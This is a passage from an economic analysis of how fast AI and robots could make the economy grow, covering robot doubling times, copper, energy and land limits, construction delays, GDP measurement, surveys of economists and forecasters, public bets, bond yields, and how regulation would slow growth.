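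Davidson and Hadshar expect each doubling to take less time as producers gain experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. In chemicals it takes between one and ten doublings, and in computer chips only a fifth of one. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

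Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. By then there are 512 times as many robots, and their number doubles every six and a half weeks. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, as in the hyperbolas that researchers fitted to the historical record, so some physical limit has to stop the acceleration.

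Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. Even if costs fell slowly with experience, increasing the number of robots that much would cut a one-year doubling time to a few days. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

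The evidence for faster doubling is much weaker than for yearly doubling. A rat grows from food that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot needs smelters, chip factories and a power grid. Davidson and Hadshar concede that a single kind of equipment with a slow learning curve could hold back everything else. Energy is already one such limit, because today's solar panels take about a year to return the energy used to make them. An economy that runs on them could not double in less than about eight months. Much thinner panels, built to last only a year, might return that energy in days or weeks, but they would need solar materials that nobody yet makes at scale.

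### Minerals, energy and land

Copper is the bulk metal most likely to run short. Average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy twice as large would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment per ton of copper, and one ten times as large would need 3.3 times as much. He argues that mining is too small a part of the economy for this to matter. Realistic increases in the equipment needed for all metals lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

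This answer is convincing for the first few doublings. But after a tenfold increase, which takes just over three doublings, the remaining copper ore would be close to the grade below which extraction takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Supplies of some rare metals, such as the dysprosium in strong magnets, would become a problem sooner.

Energy is a more serious problem. Producers have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil. Doubling the world's capital stock would use most of the rest, and expanding it fivefold would need more oil than exists. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

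Binder's main estimate allows for this by doubling the capital that mining and drilling require. Growth is slower when he explicitly models an economy without fossil fuels. With round-the-clock operation and projected 2030 prices, and before any delays or consumption, it is 57 percent a year using solar panels and batteries and 65 percent using nuclear power. Applying the delays from his main estimate would lower the solar figure to about 50 percent, and allowing for consumption would lower it to about 22 percent. Even that is probably too high, since he includes only four hours of battery storage, which would not keep factories running through the night. Cheaper panels and batteries could make up some of the difference, but part of the growth would then come from new technology as well as from robots.

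The input-output equation leaves out land. In sunny places, good solar panels might deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre. Supplying the world's current energy use of about 18 terawatts would then take 450,000 square kilometres, or 0.3 percent of all land. After eight doublings of energy use, panels would cover more than three quarters of all land. Land would therefore hardly slow the first few doublings, but it would end yearly doubling on Earth within about a decade unless output per unit of energy rose.

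### Building time

New factories produce nothing while they are under construction, and the faster the economy grows, the more this waiting costs. If r₀ is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years, a simple version of the model gives

r = r₀ × e^(−rL).

If factories take six months to build, a doubling time that would otherwise be ten months rises to about fourteen, and one that would be two months rises to about five. Improving the factories therefore helps less and less unless people or robots also build them faster.

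In his main estimate, Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, a six-month delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. With a two-year delay for buildings, or about four years of construction, growth would still be roughly 60 percent before accounting for resource limits and consumption. In his faster estimates, he assumes that permits cause no delay, though in practice they can take longer than construction.

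Chip factories could take longer to build than other plants. In a reply to readers, Binder says chips would be a small share of the capital and producers could make up for long lead times by expanding sooner, but he says he has not examined the question in detail.

### Buyers for the output

Moll and Imas count a shortage of buyers among the main obstacles to double-digit growth. Binder argues that people would have uses for the goods for some time, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also expects companies and governments to compete, and a government that feared its rival would have a strong reason to keep building. If two equal countries could each grow at the rates he estimates, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the second's productive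 capacity after two years.

The first answer covers only three or four doublings, and it requires poor people to have income or receive transfers. The second explains why states might invest far more than consumers want, as the United States did during the Second World War, but that boom ended when the government stopped buying weapons. Reinvestment could also stay close to present levels. In Binder's model of the transition, an economy that consumed 80 percent of its output would still double its power production in under six years. That averages about 12 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is far below 80 percent annual growth.

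### Robots in late 2026

All these estimates assume that robots can already do every job in industry, which is the hardest step to reach. Binder argues that what robots lack is control, since people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and to perform surgery more recently. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job could operate such machines too. But he notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. These uses show that the arms can do skilled work, but not that they can do it as fast and cheaply as a factory worker.

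By August 2026, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. That price is already low enough for Binder's calculation. Reliability is more doubtful, because a successful demonstration does not show how many hours a robot can work between failures. Binder's six-week payback assumes human-quality work for all 8,760 hours of the year. A robot that did only an eighth as much work would take almost a year to pay for itself.

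Frequent breakdowns would slow growth more if people had to fix them, because human labour would again limit production. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes, as the higher ceiling for weak links does, that displaced workers are just as good at the remaining tasks. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows such growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because the tables show how fast industry could expand once robots work, but not when they will.

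### Why GDP might not show it

Binder does not convert physical output into GDP, because prices would change so much. *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) does estimate GDP, using a much simpler calculation. It puts 100 million human-equivalent AI systems into a standard growth model, doubles their number every year, and finds that GDP would soon roughly double every year too. But an economy's physical output can double each year without its GDP doubling.

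GDP growth weights the growth of each good by how much people spend on it. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell illustrates this with an economy of two goods. Each extra unit of the old good benefits people less than the one before, while the benefit from each extra unit of the new good stays the same.

When full automation arrives, the economy becomes 30 percent more productive each year at making both goods. People already have enough of the old good, so they put all the extra capacity into the new one. After about sixteen years, they spend $66 on the new good for every dollar they spend on the old one. Then progress on the new good stops, while the quantity of the old good starts doubling every year. Each time it doubles, a unit becomes worth half as much relative to the new good, so the old good's share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is then

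(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%.

The new good makes people much better off, but measured GDP growth is far lower than the 100 percent a year it would have been without the invention.

In Trammell's example, machines make everything and production of every older good can grow explosively, but people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Baumol's cost disease is different because it involves an existing service that improves too slowly. Better statistics would not solve the problem in Trammell's example. He sets the new good's initial price so high that nobody buys it at first, so statisticians miss none of its value when it appears.

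The example assumes that people consume everything as soon as it is made. Official GDP also counts new robots and factories, which would dominate output during Binder's boom. If half of all spending went to new capital and the quantity of that capital grew by 80 percent a year, GDP would grow by at least 40 percent even if consumption did not grow. Trammell's argument is therefore much stronger for a later period, when people consume most of what the machines make, than for the years of construction.

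In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell estimates how fast GDP might eventually grow. If machines do everything, his central estimate is a million to ten million times today's growth rate. He bases this on the octopus, which can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year, and reasons that robots might one day multiply at least as fast. The middle half of his range runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate, which shows how little theory can establish here. He also sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently limits GDP growth before it rises more than tenfold. Overall, he thinks full automation will probably happen, but he gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, or roughly 30 percent a year.

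## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger, Trammell and colleagues carried out the most detailed survey of how people expect AI to affect growth. The typical respondent expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year. Even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, the typical expert expects growth of only about 4 percent a year.

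### Five groups and three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues usually group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

Respondents took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, and the written explanations with the best reasoning won prizes of $100 to $500. The prizes didn't depend on accuracy because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050.

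About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts who received an invitation finished the survey. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This reweighting lowered one of the economists' main forecasts, for growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

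Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a human professional:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

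Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, then forecast growth overall and under each one. The instructions reminded them that regulation, social norms or slow adoption could keep people from using all of AI's capabilities.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
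| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth if AI progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth if AI progress is rapid, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 80 percent range for the row above | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

Each growth figure is the median of a group's forecasts for average yearly growth over five years. Under the economists' forecast for rapid progress, the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than under their overall forecast. That difference is about as much as the economy has grown since 2016.

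Forecasts vary more within each group than between the groups. For the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, the middle half of economists gave central forecasts of 3.0 to 4.5 percent growth. The middle half of AI experts ranged from 3.1 to 10.0 percent, so a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more.

### The weight on growth above 10 percent

Karger and colleagues also combined each group's answers into one probability distribution.

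| Chance of growth above 10 percent | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, rapid progress | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 2045–2049, rapid progress | 5.0% | 10.4% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, a quarter of economists see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s, and a quarter of AI experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of about 16 percent or more. The combined distributions put all growth above 10 percent into a single category, so they give no probability for 30 percent growth. No group's median is close to 30 percent.

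Respondents probably put somewhat more weight on very fast growth than the table shows. For each forecast, they gave a middle value, a low value that they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The researchers fitted a symmetrical bell curve to these numbers. But the high value was typically further from the middle value than the low value was, so a symmetrical curve gives too little weight to very fast growth.

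A five-year average also hides short bursts of growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth exceeds 15 percent in 2029 but averages only about 7 percent from 2025 to 2029. The median economist gave growth above 5.5 percent in that period a one-in-ten chance under rapid progress. The Anthropic scenario is therefore unlikely in the economists' view, but less far-fetched than it seems if one compares 15.4 percent with 3.3 percent.

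### Why rapid progress adds so little

The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are low partly because of timing. AI reaches the level described in the rapid scenario only by the end of 2030, a year after the forecast period ends. If growth stayed at 2.4 percent through 2027, averaging 3.3 percent over the whole period would require growth of about 4.7 percent a year in 2028 and 2029.

This can't explain the forecasts for the late 2040s, when such AI would have existed for at least fifteen years. If progress is rapid, economists expect that by then people will use generative AI in 62 percent of working hours, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and labour productivity will grow by 4 percent a year. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, which would reduce annual output growth by about half a percentage point, to roughly the 3.5 percent they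 forecast.

In their written explanations, the economists mostly discussed obstacles to using AI. They pointed to the slow spread of earlier technologies and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. They also expected ageing populations, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains from AI. According to Karger and colleagues, several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts more often expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

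The survey's design may also have made the forecasts more cautious. Its forecasting page prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates.

To find out what economists disagree about, the researchers divided the total spread in their growth forecasts into four parts.

| Source of the spread | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
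|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from individuals' own uncertainty. Disagreement about how AI would affect growth accounts for far more of the spread than disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had concluded the opposite from his compendium, writing that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics".

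Despite the 0.3 percent, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter give it a chance of less than 7 percent, and another quarter give it 20 percent or more. But most believe that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from a 7 to a 20 percent chance changes expected growth by just 0.13 points. If they believed it would bring 20 percent growth, the same disagreement would change expected growth by more than two points. So Cunningham could be right about his published forecasts, which include several based on full automation, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

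Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about technology. The rapid scenario combines mental work and robotics, and two people who accept it may imagine machines with different abilities. In their written answers, respondents who departed from the scenario usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. That assumption would hold down growth if physical tasks are weak links.

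### Later surveys and the forecasters' record

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey. If rapid progress happened, experts as a whole expected growth of 5 percent in the late 2040s, compared with 4 percent in the main survey. Part of that increase may reflect who answered, because economists made up a much smaller share of the experts on this panel. Economists alone forecast 4.0 percent, compared with 3.5 percent in the main survey.

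In April and May, the same panel rated AI on a scale of historical importance on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

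This is hard to reconcile with a roughly 1 percent chance that growth exceeds 10 percent in the late 2040s. Farming increased the world's growth rate far more than tenfold. The panel may expect AI to change society much later, or in ways that GDP doesn't measure. People may also give bolder answers to a question about history than to one about a percentage.

By October the institute had found that roughly four in five people in every group expected the world to change little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). In a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists that month, 54 percent expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade, 冷眸 reports. Neither survey included a question asking for a growth rate.

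Forecasters who give growth forecasts for the next few years have hardly changed them. The 32 respondents to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expect growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029.

The reliability of these forecasts is difficult to judge. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that usually had an answer within months or a few years. No one has a record of predicting a large acceleration in growth, since the last one took place in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

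Their record on AI itself suggests they are too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Members of the spring panel, for example, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80 percent success, but a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

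But people can underestimate AI progress without underestimating growth. Economists who expected little growth in 2025 and 2026 have been about right so far, even though AI improved faster than most people predicted. The surveys are reliable evidence of what informed people believe and how unsure they are, but much weaker evidence of how fast the economy would grow with very capable AI.

### Wagers on fast growth

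*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made in August 2026, in which Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per head is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession would not count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still count only humans.

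In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP per head would rise by about 16 percent in the year to January 2030, so MacAskill's side would narrowly win the bet.

At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and Moll's side gains if it is below. The odds therefore show only that the two sides' estimates lie on either side of 20 percent. Even this threshold is approximate, because a dollar is worth less to people who have become richer. If incomes on MacAskill's side had doubled by the time they won, and each dollar were worth half as much to them, they would need a chance above 33 percent to make the bet worthwhile. This matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

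Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (November 2026) gives different stakes, $80,000 against $20,000, and adds the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. More people may have joined the bet since August, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

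Older bets run for longer. Matthew Barnett wins one against Ted Sanders if, before 2043, world output or energy use rises 30 percent above its previous yearly peak, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. The economist Bryan Caplan, who expects AI to take decades to matter, as electricity did, offered to bet against Barnett too. Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky expects dramatic change but doesn't know whether it will be good or bad, according to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

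A few people negotiated all these odds privately. The price in a market with many traders would contain more information, because anyone who thought it was wrong could trade and move it. The closest such market is for government bonds.

### What interest rates should show

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. If most investors expected very fast growth, lenders would therefore demand higher interest. The standard equation is

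r = ρ + θ × g,

where r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the expected growth of consumption per head. This is the saving formula behind Binder's and Korinek and Suh's growth rates, solved for the interest rate, so ρ is again people's impatience and θ their preference for steady consumption. With ρ at 0.5 percent and θ at 1, growth of 1.5 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 10.5 percent.

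The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that bond markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. They added that fear of human extinction should also raise interest rates, because people save less if they may not live to spend the money. Low long-term rates would then be evidence against both rapid AI-driven growth and extinction. In data from many countries, they found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

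How much bond yields can show depends on how sure investors are. Suppose they consider two possibilities for the next thirty years. In one, consumption per head grows by 1.5 percent a year throughout. In the other, it grows by 1.5 percent for ten years and by 10 percent for the following twenty. With the same values for ρ and θ, a thirty-year bond that pays out at the end would have these real yields:

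| Chance of fast growth | Real yield per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 7.7% |

A 20 percent chance of an economic transformation raises the bond's yield by only 0.6 percentage points. Investors value the bond mainly because they will need the money if growth stays slow, so the possibility of fast growth hardly affects its price. Yields can therefore rule out a widespread belief that explosive growth is nearly certain, but not a belief that it has a 20 percent chance.

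Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent in 2025, up from about zero in 2021. In the example, that yield would correspond to a chance of nearly 20 percent. But if ρ were 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the same yield would correspond to a chance of zero, and nobody can measure ρ that precisely. The rise since 2021 is also weak evidence about AI, because central banks raised interest rates sharply in those years to bring down inflation, and governments borrowed heavily.

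Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of these problems in a 2025 study by looking only at the days around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average around these releases and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth. In the standard model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. But prices react only to surprises, so yields could also fall after an impressive release if investors had expected something better. The study also covers few releases, and other news affects yields in the same weeks.

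Economists also dispute whether the equation applies. It treats the country as one person whose consumption grows at the average rate. If AI's gains went mostly to owners of capital, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would push rates down while GDP grew quickly. Greater uncertainty about future income has the same effect. An investor who is sure that rates will soar in fifteen years may still have to wait most of that time for a bet against bonds to pay off, so a few well-informed traders may not be able to correct bond prices.

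Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate investors use to value those profits today. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel out for the market as a whole. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500 index, depending on the definition, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). This suggests investors expect these companies to earn large profits, which could happen even if the economy grew by only 2.5 percent a year. Investors may also be wrong about the profits. The macroeconomists in that survey, from late 2026, mostly expect no recession before 2029, but they consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next one.

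## How restrictions lower growth: mechanisms and past evidence

Most forecasts of growth above 10 percent are for economies in which governments place few restrictions on AI and robots. How much output a restriction would prevent depends on how fast output would have grown without it, and on whether it delays that growth, slows it or limits how far output can grow.

### Delay, slower growth and a ceiling

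The table compares these three effects in an economy that AI would otherwise cause to grow by 10 percent a year. In the delay case, a government holds AI back for one year, during which output grows by 2 percent. In the ceiling case, growth continues at 10 percent until output is five times its starting level and then stops. (In practice it would slow down earlier.)

| Years from the start | One-year delay | Growth of 8% instead of 10% | Ceiling at five times the starting level |
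|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% lower | 9% lower | no effect |
| 10 | 7% lower | 17% lower | no effect |
| 20 | 7% lower | 31% lower | 26% lower |
| 30 | 7% lower | 42% lower | 71% lower |

A ceiling does not reduce output for the first sixteen years, but after thirty years it reduces output more than either alternative. A ten-year forecast would not show this loss.

A one-off pause delays growth. Slow permits for power stations and data centres reduce the growth rate, because every new project has to wait. A law that reserves a job for licensed people puts a ceiling on output. A cap on computing power for training can have any of these effects, depending on how long it lasts and how quickly developers learn to get better results from less of it.

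### A 90-day wait

If a restriction shifts the whole path of output by D years and output would have grown at rate g, the loss on any later date is

share of output lost = 1 − (1 + g)^(−D).

| Growth per year | Loss from a 90-day delay | Loss from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 30% | 6% | 23% |
| 80% | 13% | 44% |

These figures assume that all growth stops during the wait. If the economy still grows by 2 percent a year without new AI, the loss at 4 percent growth is half as large, while the loss at 80 percent growth is still about 13 percent. In both cases, the economy then returns to its old growth rate but stays behind where it would have been. Over ten years, a single 90-day stop would lower average annual growth from 80 to 77 percent, or from 4 to 3.9 percent.

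The loss is much larger if developers have to wait before every new generation of AI. If a company needs a year to develop each generation, a 90-day wait slows progress by a fifth. If automated research cuts the development time to 90 days, the same wait halves the pace. If it cuts the time to a week, the wait still limits the company to fewer than four generations a year, much like the minimum training time in Ord's argument. A fixed waiting period therefore slows an intelligence explosion far more than it slows gradual progress, although developers could do some of the next generation's work while they wait.

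### Caps on training

Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on training runs above roughly 10^27 operations for some time, because runs of that size need so much hardware. But better software steadily reduces the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed cap will eventually allow systems that it rules out today.

A fixed cap on computing power would work like a long delay if training requirements keep falling. For example, if a system needs 100 times as much computing power as the cap allows, and requirements keep falling by two thirds a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate, developers could train it legally after about four years. At the slower rates Erdil and Besiroglu cite from earlier studies of image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 or 16 months, it would take five or nine years.

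The delay could be longer if the cap also covered experiments, because researchers need computing power to discover better software. Governments could also lower the cap as software improved, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could do so indefinitely. The human brain shows that human-level ability needs no more energy or data than one person uses, so enforcement might eventually require monitoring very small computers everywhere.

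### Permits and building time

In an economy where factories build more factories, permit delays lower the growth rate because every round of investment has to wait. By Binder's simple formula for construction delays, an industrial economy that would double every ten months without delays grows by about 85 percent a year if construction takes six months. Adding two years for permits reduces growth to about 42 percent a year.

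The same two-year wait lowers growth by only about 0.3 percentage points in an economy that would otherwise grow by 4 percent a year. Permit rules that have little effect on growth today could therefore be one of the main limits on growth if robots made the economy grow much faster.

### Tasks reserved for people

Suppose a law reserves a fifth of all tasks for people, while AI does the rest in unlimited quantity at no cost. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula for weak links implies that output can rise at most fivefold if human work in the reserved tasks stays fixed. A fivefold rise over ten years is about 17 percent growth a year. If all displaced workers move into the reserved tasks and do them equally well, the limit rises to 25-fold, or about 38 percent a year.

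| Share of tasks reserved | Ceiling, human work fixed | Growth per year over ten years | Ceiling, all displaced workers move | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 35% | 400 times | 82% |
| 20% | 5 times | 17% | 25 times | 38% |
| 25% | 4 times | 15% | 16 times | 32% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 4 times | 15% |

To keep average annual growth below 30 percent over those ten years, a law would have to reserve about 7 percent of tasks for people if no displaced workers moved into the reserved tasks, and about 27 percent if they all did. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 0.3, reserving a fifth of tasks limits output to twice its starting level when no displaced workers move, and to ten times that level when they all do.

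Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, applies similar reasoning to AI that people can't trust to work unsupervised. If people kept doing a quarter of tasks for that reason, and tasks were poor substitutes for one another, explosive growth might not happen. The calculation would be the same if a law, rather than distrust, kept people doing those tasks.

A rule that requires human sign-off is much less restrictive than one that reserves the whole task. If a doctor who used to spend thirty minutes on a diagnosis now spends three minutes checking one, each doctor can handle ten times as many cases. If the same were true of every reserved task, the fivefold ceiling would become 50-fold. Requiring a signature barely slows work if one person may approve a thousand decisions an hour, but a check that quick is probably worthless.

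Which tasks a law reserves for people matters as much as how many. By Restrepo's reasoning, reserving live theatre would barely affect growth, but reserving the repair of power lines could limit the whole economy.

### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation among the three strongest arguments against explosive growth. They find this objection more plausible than it was a decade earlier, because AI now depends on large stocks of data and chips that governments can find. Governments could limit training, forbid unsupervised AI in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers lose access to data. A visible failure of an AI system could frighten the public into demanding such rules.

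They still think it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, mainly because AI able to replace most workers could multiply output many times over, and any country that banned it would give up that gain. It might also fall behind militarily. They therefore expect AI rules to be more like nuclear arms control than like the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has not stopped new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

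Their historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, skilled workers left anyway and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from foreigners who wanted it, so the case is better evidence about controls on exporting chips than about a country that restricts AI at home, or several countries that agree to do so.

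Competition between countries also depends on how much growth is at stake. If one country grows by 2 percent a year and its rival by 30 percent, the rival's economy more than triples relative to the first in five years. If the rival grows by 4 percent, it gains only 10 percent. Governments would thus be under the most pressure to abandon the restrictions that reduce growth the most, and might keep those with smaller effects for decades. They also have to make many decisions when voters can already see the data centre but not yet the tenfold increase in output.

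Erdil and Besiroglu's "unlikely" refers only to the chance that rules could keep growth near its historical rate for several decades. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, and their judgment would still hold if rules lowered growth from 30 percent to 10 percent or postponed faster growth by ten years.

### Rules that predate AI

Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay from 2023, argues that AI could transform daily life and still leave productivity growth almost unchanged. He points out that productivity grew unusually slowly in the smartphone era. In his account, the largest industries are held back by politics and institutions more than by a shortage of intelligence:

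- **Housing:** Local land-use rules drive up costs in major cities. Estate agents still take nearly 6 percent of most US sale prices, even though buyers can search online.
- **Energy:** Companies that want to build power plants, pipelines or transmission lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- **Transport:** The Biden administration opposed reducing the crew of cargo trains by even one person, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years.
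- **Health:** The cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Dourado blames most of this increase on dysfunction in the industry, so changing the law alone would not reverse it.

He expects AI to disrupt media quickly because anyone is allowed to publish. But media is only about 2 percent of world output, so even enormous progress there would add little to growth.

A reply in the online discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* argues that one fast-growing industry could be enough to speed up growth in the whole economy. Chip production could become the main source of faster growth around 2040 if it grew by 30 percent a year, or around 2030 if it grew by 100 percent a year. This is possible only if people keep spending more on chips. An industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy and grows by 30 percent a year adds 0.3 percentage points to total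 growth. At that rate, it would have to reach 10 percent of the economy to add 3 points.

Dourado's argument affects some forecasts more than others. Jones and Tonetti base their slow forecast on seventy years of US data, so it already includes the effect of zoning, licensing and permits. Subtracting more for those rules would count them twice. Binder's physical estimates and the *GATE* simulation leave most such rules out, so their growth rates need a larger correction. Dourado also treats these obstacles as fixed, although governments might remove them if the gains became large enough.

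### Nuclear power, crops and medicines

Rich countries have restricted several useful technologies for decades, including nuclear power. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares seven countries. US construction costs rose several-fold between reactors begun in the late 1960s and those finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, while South Korean costs fell. Because both countries used the same basic technology, rising costs are not inherent in it.

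Safety rules explain only part of the US increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that poor productivity on building sites was also important. But rules can lower productivity indirectly, for example by requiring a design change that stops work, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Even losing cheap nuclear power completely would probably have had a small effect on growth. Americans spend about 2 percent of GDP on electricity. If cheap reactors had halved the price of electricity, the task formula would give a one-time gain of about 1 percent of output. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

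The European Union has approved almost no genetically modified crops for farming since 1998. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), which covers 147 studies from around the world, found that such crops raised yields by 22 percent on average and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. If crops make up 1 percent of an economy, a 22 percent increase in yields is worth a one-time gain of about 0.2 percent of GDP. European farmers import genetically modified soya as animal feed, which further reduces the loss from the EU's restrictions.

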